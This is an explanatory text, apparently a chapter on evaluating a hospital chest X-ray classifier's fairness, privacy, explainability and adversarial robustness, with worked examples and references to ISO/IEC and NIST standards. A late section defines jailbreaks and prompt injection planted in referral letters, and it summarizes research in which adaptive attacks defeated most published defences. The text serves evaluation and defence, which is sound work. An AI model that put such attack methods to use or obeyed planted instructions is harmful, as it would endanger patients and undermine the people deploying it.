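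In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores. They showed that calibration within each group is compatible with two balance conditions only if the groups have equal prevalence or prediction is perfect. The balance conditions are that urgent patients have the same average score in both groups, and that routine patients do too.

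To see why, let u be the average score of urgent patients and r the average score of routine patients, and suppose each is the same at both hospitals. Kleinberg and colleagues define calibration to mean that, for example, 70 per cent of patients with a score of 0.7 are urgent. If the scores are calibrated in this sense, the average score at each hospital equals its proportion of urgent patients. So 0.5u + 0.5r = 0.5 at the emergency hospital, and 0.2u + 0.8r = 0.2 at the quieter one. The only solution is u = 1 and r = 0, so the classifier must be certain and correct about every patient.

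Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal across groups. The result applies to any method of scoring, so radiologists who scored the images by hand would face the same conflict.

A classifier can still satisfy some of these measures together. In the two-hospital example, the classifier satisfies both equality of opportunity and predictive parity, but its false-alarm rates are unequal. That seems a reasonable compromise for sorting X-rays, since a false alarm usually takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a missed collapsed lung can kill. The choice was harder for COMPAS, because a false alarm could mean a harsher bail decision or sentence.

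### What a fairness gap is worth

The same gap can do much more harm in one setting than in another. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties, multiplied by the difference in how often the groups are rated high-risk.

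The formula also applies to waiting times. Suppose radiologists read flagged images after 20 minutes and all others after four hours, and the classifier misses 30 per cent of urgent cases among women and 20 per cent among men. Women with urgent cases then wait on average 22 minutes longer than men with urgent cases (220 × 0.10). If the hospital had enough radiologists to read unflagged images after 30 minutes, the same difference in miss rates would make these women wait only one minute longer on average.

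The gap may also be hard to measure. The hospital's 1,000 test images included 100 urgent ones. If 50 of those are from women and 50 from men, and the classifier misses 10 of the women's and 5 of the men's, the gap is 0.10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.24. Because that interval includes zero, the test can't show whether women fare worse. The gap is even harder to measure for smaller groups, which the hospital may still need to check. ISO/IEC points out that a system can be unbiased by gender and by race separately and still be biased against a particular combination of the two.

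Even a very large test depends on the accuracy of its labels. Suppose 100 women in the test set have a collapsed lung, but the doctors who labelled the images overlooked 20 of them. If the classifier catches 72 of the 80 labelled cases and none of the 20 overlooked ones, its measured miss rate is 10 per cent, but its true miss rate is 28 per cent. A classifier that has learned to miss the same kinds of cases as the doctors will look fair when the tester compares it with their labels.

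### What the bias standards ask for

TR 24027 is a technical report, so its procedure for measuring fairness is advisory. Before testing, the evaluator decides which groups matter, chooses and justifies the measures, and sets an allowable difference between groups, which ISO/IEC calls "delta". The evaluator then calculates each measure for each group. If the differences are within delta, the system can count as sufficiently fair.

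ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), or TS 12791, builds on that report and is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. The final draft requires an organisation to set its tolerances for correctness before the evaluation, justify them in writing, and document why it chose its measures. If results differ between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It must also test extreme inputs for each group at risk, which for the hospital might include very faint images of women as well as of men.

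Makers sometimes leave sex or ethnicity out of the training data to try to prevent discrimination, but other features can act as proxies for the missing one, and a tester who doesn't know which patients are women can't compare them with men. The draft therefore requires the group label as separate metadata for checking the quality of the training data, wherever the available data can identify the group.

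Europe has adopted ISO/IEC's bias documents, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies under the AI Act, points out that they remain technical recommendations or specifications rather than standards. The European standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In February, the drafting group was still adjusting it and aimed to send it to the Commission by mid-June, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German standards body DIN lists an English draft dated November in its catalogue entry, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026).

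Its scope includes bias that the system's provider or deployer does not want, judged by their own specification of the system and within the framework of the AI Act. This could be a weakness because patients are neither providers nor deployers. If the specification omits miss rates for women, the provider might argue that a gap in those rates is outside the scope, although the reference to the Act should limit this argument.

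A more specific document may eventually help the hospital. ETUC reports that ISO/IEC members were voting in February on whether to start work on TS 26312, which would describe how healthcare organisations can identify and treat bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI systems.

### Differential privacy

NIST's account of privacy includes freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's ability to consent to disclosure of facts about their bodies, data or reputation. No single number covers all of that. The measures with the firmest mathematical basis cover only how much a trained model reveals about individual records in its training data. A model can reveal sensitive information even if nobody recovers an image from it. If the maker trained the classifier only on X-rays of patients from a tuberculosis clinic, anyone who learned that a particular woman's X-ray was in the training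 set would know that she had been to the clinic.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

In other words, adding or removing one patient's record hardly changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the probabilities with and without the record, and δ (delta, unrelated to the fairness tolerance of the same name) allows a small departure from that limit. Smaller values give more protection, but if both were zero, no record could influence the classifier, so it would learn nothing from its training data. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping how much any record can change the model at each training step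 and then adding random noise, which often reduces accuracy.

Because the guarantee applies to the training procedure, the hospital can't confirm it by examining the finished classifier. It needs both the maker's proof and evidence that the software implements the procedure described in the proof. Special Publication 800-226, NIST's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, is meant for this kind of check.

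The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. If it protects a single image at ε = 1 and δ = 0, a patient who contributed ten images has only a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. A maker could still truthfully advertise ε = 1.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack used to test privacy. The tester takes some images that were in the training set and some that were not, and tries to tell them apart using only the classifier's outputs. In a simple version, the tester guesses that an image was in the training set if the classifier is unusually confident about it, since models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones.

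The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

advantage = TPR − FPR

If the attack identifies 600 of 1,000 training images but wrongly labels 500 of 1,000 other images as training images, its advantage is 0.60 − 0.50, or 0.10. Random guessing has an advantage of zero, and a perfect attack an advantage of one.

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on this number. With δ at zero, the definition implies that TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR. Applied to the attacker's "not in the training set" guesses, it also implies that 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR). Together these give

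advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.05. At ε = 1 it is 0.46, which an attacker would reach with a true positive rate of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.27. At ε = 8 it is above 0.999, so the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing, although real attacks may fall far short of the ceiling.

Differential privacy limits how well any attack can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet, while a membership test measures only how well one attack works. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is private, but a successful one can disprove a privacy claim. For example, if the maker promised ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an attack reached an advantage of 0.60 on a large sample, then either the proof or the software is wrong.

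Membership tests can mislead if the training images differ from the comparison images in other ways. If the training images date from 2019 and the others from 2025, an attack may only be detecting the newer X-ray machine. An average score can also hide serious leaks. An attack that identified 10 of 1,000 training images with certainty, and never wrongly flagged an image from outside the training set, would have an advantage of just 0.01, yet it would reveal for certain that ten patients' images were used in training. The hospital should therefore also measure how many training images an attack can identify while wrongly flagging almost no others.

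Both methods leave out most of what privacy covers. A classifier could have a very low ε even if its maker had obtained every image without consent. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from revealing things about new patients, such as a condition they never agreed to be tested for. NIST mentions this kind of inference as a new privacy risk from AI. ISO/IEC's project 27091 is broader and gives guidance on how organisations can deal with privacy risks in AI systems, but general guidance doesn't give buyers a pass mark.

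### Measures of explainability

An explanation of the classifier's result has to match what the classifier did and make sense to the person reading it. A complete list of the classifier's millions of internal weights would meet the first requirement but not the second. Whether an explanation makes sense also depends on the reader, and NIST calls for descriptions that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill.

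Fidelity is the usual name for the match. One way to measure it applies when the explanation is a simpler model, such as a short set of rules meant to imitate the classifier:

fidelity = images on which both give the same answer / all images

A set of rules can have high fidelity without explaining the classifier. If the classifier flags 10 per cent of images, the single rule "always routine" has a fidelity of 0.90 and explains nothing. Rules can also give the same answers as the classifier for different reasons, so even a fidelity of 0.99 would not show that they capture how the classifier works.

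Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, and testers often check them with a deletion test. They blank out the highlighted areas, starting with the most important, and record the classifier's score after each step. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 0.9 for "urgent". If blanking the top-ranked tenth of the image lowers the score to 0.3, and blanking a random tenth lowers it only to 0.8, the top-ranked tenth probably contains something that the classifier uses. The test result is the average score over all the steps, and lower is better.

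An X-ray with black holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image has become strange rather than because the deleted area mattered. Filling the holes with grey or a blur instead of black can also change the result. Testers can retrain the classifier on images with the areas removed, but they are then testing a different classifier.

Explanation methods also give conflicting results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular methods to the same models and found that the methods often differed on which features mattered most. One of their measures of agreement was the share of top features that two methods had in common. If two heat maps each marked the ten most important regions of an X-ray and shared three of them, the agreement would be 0.3. The data scientists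 they interviewed regularly encountered such conflicts and had no principled way to resolve them.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues erased what image classifiers had learned by replacing their weights with random ones. Some saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Such a map can't explain why the classifier flagged an image, even if it convincingly traces the outline of a lung.

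User studies test whether explanations help people. The hospital could ask radiologists to work through similar cases with and without heat maps, and record how often they accept correct flags and overrule wrong ones. Asking them whether they like the maps would reveal much less. ISO/IEC describes automation bias as the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and ignore contradictory information, even when that information is correct, and a persuasive map could well make this worse. If radiologists accepted more of both the correct and the wrong flags when using the maps, the maps would be increasing their trust without helping them judge when to trust the system. The final draft of TS 12791 requires testing with users, where appropriate, to check whether the interface design reinforces bias, and ISO/IEC gives over-reliance on the system as one possible cause.

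Explainability has the weakest measures of the three factors because the tester usually has no right answer to compare with. A fairness tester has labels, however imperfect, and a privacy tester knows which images were in the training set, but nobody has an independent record of what the classifier based its output on. Researchers can create a known answer, for example by training a classifier on images where a small printed tag gives away the label, then checking whether the heat map highlights the tag. An explanation method that fails this test deserves little confidence, but one that passes may still fail on a collapsed lung, which is much subtler than a tag.

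Portail Qualité describes TS 6254 as covering "objectives and approaches" for explainability and interpretability. The hospital could use the taxonomy in ISO/IEC 12792 as a checklist and count how many items the maker has supplied, but that would measure transparency rather than explainability.

### Who sets the threshold

The ISO/IEC texts on fairness mostly regulate how an organisation chooses a measure and reports the result. TR 24027 gives no value for delta, and TS 12791 leaves the tolerances to the organisation. NIST likewise leaves the specific measures and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement for every factor.

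There is at least one exception. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), a fairness standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre sets thresholds for identifying unfair bias. But it covers only supervised learning on tabular data (rows and columns, as in loan applications), so it wouldn't apply to chest X-rays.

Leaving the threshold open is defensible because the same gap in miss rates can delay women by 22 minutes in one hospital and one minute in another. Any universal limit would be too lax for the first or needlessly strict for the second. However, a maker can choose the measure as well as the limit, so the maker of the classifier in the two-hospital example could report that 80 per cent of flags are correct in both places and leave out the fourfold difference in false alarms. A written justification does little to prevent this if nobody at the hospital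 questions it. In its list of techniques for treating bias, ISO/IEC recommends using several measures, broken down by group, partly to avoid gaming.

The hospital can protect itself more simply by asking for the four counts for each group instead of a fairness score. It can then calculate every measure in the table except calibration, which also requires the model's scores, and decide for itself which gaps between groups are acceptable for its patients.

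## What is adversarial robustness, and how is it measured?

The four counts for each group come from X-rays that nobody has tampered with. Suppose someone changes the pixels of an urgent X-ray in a pattern too faint to see, and the classifier now marks it as routine. The altered X-ray is an adversarial example, which is an input changed, often only a little, to make the model get it wrong. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep performing when someone chooses inputs to cause errors.

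Testers usually report adversarial robustness as two accuracies, one for clean images and one for altered images. The noise test is reported in a similar way, but the two tests differ in how the tester gets the altered images.

### The worst case within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a formal definition that much later work has adopted. They start from a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a model with weights θ gives a wrong answer for an image x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training makes the average loss small. For adversarial robustness, they first choose a set S of changes that the attacker may make. For each image, they then take the change δ in that set that does the most damage:

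ρ(θ) = E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

ρ is the average, over images, of the worst case among the permitted changes to each image. If ρ is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted change that fools the model.

The set S is usually a ball, meaning every change whose size is at most ε (epsilon, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). Researchers usually measure size with the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it lets the attacker change one pixel a lot or many pixels a little.

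Testers normally report robust accuracy instead of the loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change in S.

The ball only approximates the set of images that look the same, and Mądry and colleagues call for better notions of similarity. Turning an X-ray by two degrees changes many pixels by more than 8/255, but no radiologist would read it differently. The definition also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. That is a safe assumption for a photograph of a lorry, but the edge of a small collapsed lung can be so faint that a large enough ε would let the attacker erase it. A classifier that then answered "routine" would be correct for the altered image, but the definition would count its answer as an error.

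### Why a noise test can't replace it

An attacker can search for the images and patterns on which the classifier is weakest, whereas an ageing detector or a new X-ray machine may cause errors without any such search. Suppose one noise pattern in a million makes the classifier miss a particular collapsed lung. A test with 1,000 random patterns will almost certainly not find it. If noise is the only danger, the hospital needn't worry much, because the detector is just as unlikely to produce the pattern. But if an attacker can search for the pattern, its rarity no longer protects the hospital.

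A simple classifier shows how much an attacker can gain by searching for a harmful change instead of adding random noise. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. All the weights have the same size w, but some are positive and some are negative. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about εw × √50,176, or 224εw. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel in the harmful direction and shift the score by 50,176εw, which is 224 times as much. Neural networks are more complicated, but over very small changes they often behave similarly enough for the attacker to gain a large advantage.

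RobustBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers, shows the gap. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set it up because tests of robustness are error-prone and tend to overestimate it. In their results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary classifier gets 94.78 per cent of clean images right. It gets 73.46 per cent right under common corruptions such as fog and blur, and none under attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

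Resistance to attack doesn't guarantee resistance to bad weather either. On 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary classifier scored 74.4 per cent, while three classifiers trained to withstand attacks scored 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 per cent. Croce and colleagues add that such training does help on average across all types of corruption. The hospital still needs both tests, since it can't infer either result from the other.

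### Testing by attack

Nobody can try every change in the ball, so the tester searches for a harmful one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The tester starts from the X-ray, or from a random point near it, and calculates the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction. If a pixel has now moved further than ε from its original value, the attack pulls it back to the limit. Then it repeats:

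x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the changed input back within the limit ε. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel could reach the limit in four steps, but the harmful direction can change along the way, so testers usually allow more steps.

Because the search can get stuck, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs produced different altered images with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that points with much higher loss might exist, but that such a search would be unlikely to find them.

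As with membership inference, a failed attack is weak evidence that a model would withstand a stronger one. If PGD finds a harmful change for 300 of the 1,000 X-rays and the classifier had already got 60 others wrong, robust accuracy is at most 0.64. It may be lower, because PGD may have missed harmful changes to some of the remaining 640 images. Testing with attacks therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower it. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a model classifies 46 of 50 clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 29 after a simple PGD attack. A better version of PGD reduces that to 27, and another version with a different loss reduces it to 26, so the same model's measured robust accuracy falls from 58 to 52 per cent.

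AutoAttack, the benchmark's default test, is designed to give results that don't depend on the tester's skill. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a package of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has finished. Two are improved forms of PGD, a third looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. One model in the benchmark had a reported robust accuracy of 58 per cent, but AutoAttack measured it at 53.42 per cent.

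### Defences that failed

Fixed attacks have their own weakness, because a defence can stop them from finding harmful changes that still exist. If the maker of the X-ray classifier rounded every pixel to one of a few grey levels, a tiny change to a pixel would usually have no effect on the output. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so PGD would have no direction to follow and the classifier would look robust. A slightly larger change could still push pixels over a rounding boundary and fool it.

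Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), it can arise when a defence makes gradients non-existent or incorrect, makes them random, or passes the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that had been presented at one 2018 machine-learning conference as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they developed attacks that could get around each type.

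An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. After 2018 more researchers tried to test their own defences this way, but they often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive tests. The inventor of a defence has little reason to keep trying to break it after the first few attacks fail, so the hospital should prefer results from testers who wanted to break the classifier.

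RobustBench deals with the problem partly by restricting which models it accepts. In general, a model must have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they come with a proof. RobustBench also accepts results from outside adaptive attacks, aiming to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens models for signs of obfuscated gradients before the main test. One sign is a large discrepancy between the results of attacks with full access to the model and attacks without it, since full access ought to help.

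### Certification

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the output for a given image. Like a differential-privacy guarantee, it also covers future attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model both classifies correctly and can certify at that limit. (ISO/IEC has separate documents on formal methods, which seek proofs of this kind, and on statistical testing.)

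*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods of certifying robustness from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful change to an image exists, but in 2019 none had been shown to work beyond moderate-sized networks. A conservative method either proves that no harmful change exists or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the image is safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

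Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses PGD to calculate an upper limit on the verified accuracy that any proof method could reach on each network. Suppose a method certifies 550 of the 1,000 X-rays and the best attack leaves 640 correctly classified, both for the same model and the same ball. Robust accuracy is then between 0.55 and 0.64. The other 90 images that withstood the attack were not certified, so it is unknown whether a harmful change exists for them.

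A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same, but that answer may still be wrong. The classifier that marks every image as routine would have a certified accuracy of 0.90 at every ε, so the hospital should ask for the certified accuracy on urgent images separately.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to produce a certificate. It builds a new classifier around an existing one. To classify an X-ray, the new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).

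Suppose σ is 0.5 and the old classifier answers "urgent" for 90 per cent of the noisy copies and "routine" for 10 per cent. Cohen and colleagues proved that the new classifier's answer can't change for any alteration with an L2 size below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

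R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof uses the least favourable classifier that fits the observed percentages. When an attacker alters the X-ray, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. This does the most harm if the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary with all the copies marked "routine" on the far side. With 90 per cent of the copies marked "urgent", that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the original image. An alteration of size 0.3 moves the cloud 0.6 standard deviations towards it, and the share of "urgent" answers falls to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75 per cent. At a size of 0.64, the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same percentages would do at least as well. The proof uses no other facts about the old classifier, so the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also showed that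 nobody can prove a larger radius from these percentages alone.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If σ rises to 1 but the noise hides so much of the lung that pA falls to 0.7, R is only 0.52.

In practice the tester must estimate pA. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and 100,000 more to calculate a cautious lower limit for its probability, leaving at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. If the tester in our example used 10,000 copies and counted 9,000 "urgent" answers, the lower limit would be about 0.89 and the certified radius about 0.61. This takes a lot of computing. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

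The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the hospital would have to install that version and run it on many noisy copies of each X-ray. It can use far fewer copies for everyday predictions, but the classifier then abstains when the vote is too close. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 copies of each, and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker may be able to force abstentions with a change just inside the certified radius. The hospital could send those X-rays straight to a radiologist, but an attacker who forced enough abstentions could fill the urgent queue.

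A radius of 0.64 is also small for an image of this size. An attacker could change a single pixel by 163 of its 255 steps, but a change spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels of the X-ray would be less than one step per pixel.

### Certificates without sampling

Another approach limits how much the network's output can change when its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some L2 distance never changes the output score by more than K times that distance. Suppose the X-ray classifier labels an image "urgent" when its score is above zero, and K is 1. An image with a score of 0.6 then stays urgent under every change with an L2 distance smaller than 0.6. The certificate involves no sampling and no chance of error, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that it requires only a single run of the network.

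It is hard to build an accurate network with a small known K. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but usually one so large that the certified radius is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps K at 1 for the whole network by constraining each layer to preserve or shrink distances. Most earlier networks of this type had fewer than 32 million parameters, while *LipNeXt* scales to between one and two billion for ImageNet.

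Smoothing has also improved. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) raises this to 64 per cent. Its method first removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Since the cleaned copies can differ from real photographs, the method also trains the classifier on the cases where the cleaning goes most badly wrong.

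### Current figures

The table gives leading results from attacks and recent results from certification. "At most" marks an upper bound from AutoAttack or a stronger attack, and "at least" marks a certified lower bound. For smoothing, the lower bound holds with high probability.

| Source | Dataset | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | at most 73.71% |
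| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | at most 84.97% |
| Croce and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | at most 59.68% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | at least 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | at least 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | at least 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | at least 22.4% |
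| Hedayatnia and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 75.2% | at least 62.8% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 79% | at least 74% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 79% | at least 64% |

The attack results have changed little recently. The leading CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. Its lead is small and somewhat uncertain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 models from the benchmark, reports 75.28 per cent for a model that Croce and colleagues' table ranks second with 73.10 per cent, and the higher figure would put that model first.

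Hedayatnia and colleagues' ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around 64 runs from about 54 to 73.

In the table, the best ImageNet model under attack has a robust accuracy of at most 59.68 per cent, while another model has at least 64 per cent. These figures are compatible because they describe different models and balls of very different sizes. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 colour values. The L∞ limit lets the attacker change each value by four steps, whereas an L2 change of 1.0, spread evenly, changes each by about two-thirds of one step. An L2 certificate therefore implies only a much smaller L∞ certificate. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting smoothing's L2 guarantees to L∞ can nevertheless match the best certified L∞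 results.

### Language models and attack success rates

If the maker added a language model that reads the referral letter attached to each X-ray, a tester would have trouble defining a ball around the letter, because text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. The number of changed words or characters is a poor measure of whether two letters mean the same thing. Deleting "no" from "no collapsed lung" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning and change nearly every word.

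Many attackers don't start from an innocent text, so they don't have to stay close to one. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and can write the whole prompt from scratch. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as the referral letter. There is often no single correct output to compare the model's response with, so a person or another model has to judge whether the attack worked.

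Testers therefore usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks that achieve their goal / attacks tried

This avoids the need for a distance, but the result then depends on which attacks the tester tried and how often. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a tester could report either 1 or 63 per cent for the same model. Without an agreed set of changes, certified accuracy also has no natural equivalent.

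A low attack success rate can also mislead, for the same reason as a failed PGD attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and gave them substantial computing power. They used four types of attack (gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers) and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

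The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against two defences for prompt injection, but an adaptive search raised the rates above 95 per cent. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried.

These results aren't a ranking of the defences, because no common evaluation procedure existed and Nasr and colleagues largely followed each original paper's own. They also set aside how much effort an attack takes. They argued that a defence which falls to a day's work on ordinary hardware isn't secure in the way that encryption is. A hospital might still pay for a defence that turned a one-minute attack into a one-day attack, if few people would spend a day on it. But a success rate near zero on old attacks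 wouldn't show how much delay the defence adds.

### What has to accompany the number

The hospital should start with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. An outsider who can only send in X-rays and see whether they come back as urgent is much weaker than a former employee of the model's maker who has a copy of the weights. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between full access to the model, access to its output scores, and access to its final answers only. If the attacker's goal is to hide collapsed lungs, the attack has to make urgent images come back as routine, so a robust accuracy that also counts false alarms would partly measure errors that don't help the attacker.

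It is harder to decide which changes to permit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's usual limit of 8/255 is unrealistically generous, because simple programs can detect nearly all the altered images. This is a fair objection if the hospital runs such a program, but the attacker may adapt to it, as Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 by getting past ten published detectors. For the X-ray classifier, a limit based on what people can see may be too strict on the attacker, because the classifier sorts images before any radiologist looks at them. A visible alteration could still leave a patient waiting four hours. Testing with only one norm can also miss weaknesses to other kinds of change, so *Auto-ART* tests models with L∞, L2 and L1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

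The last element is the attack budget, which covers the attacks the tester ran, the number of steps and restarts, the number of queries or hours of human effort, and whether anyone adapted the attacks to the defence. The maker of the X-ray classifier might truthfully report a robust accuracy of 0.85 at 1/255, 0.70 at 4/255 after ten steps of PGD, 0.58 at 4/255 after AutoAttack, and zero at 16/255, all for the same model. If a brochure gave only "robust accuracy: 0.85", the hospital could not use the figure, because it would not know the perturbation size or the attack budget.

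## What do the ISO/IEC standards on neural-network robustness ask an assessor to do?

The maker of the X-ray classifier can choose the perturbation size and the attack budget, and both change the result. ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, is the closest thing to an official procedure for making these choices. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys the methods. Part 2 is an international standard on proving robustness, and Part 3 is the draft standard on statistical testing from which the hospital's noise test came. The requirements in Parts 2 and 3 mostly concern what the assessor must define, justify and record.

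### Part 1: three kinds of method and a workflow

In Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021) sorts the methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets, and another tester can reproduce the results. Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole set of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. For example, radiologists might use the classifier for a month and report whether it behaved acceptably, though other radiologists might disagree. ISO/IEC expects assessors to combine methods, because each covers only some aspects of robustness.

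The workflow has six steps. The assessor first states the robustness goals and chooses metrics for them. A usable goal specifies which inputs count, whether they include images that no real machine could produce, and which metric applies. Requiring the classifier to be robust to images unlike its training images isn't enough, because the classifier might handle every image from a new X-ray machine but fail on every image of a knee.

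The next step is to write a test plan that sets out the data, the methods and the reasons for choosing them. ISO/IEC refers to the standard for clinical investigations of medical devices for details of what to include, so the hospital's research staff may find the format familiar. The assessor then runs the tests, analyses the results with the chosen metrics, interprets them, and decides whether the classifier has met the goals.

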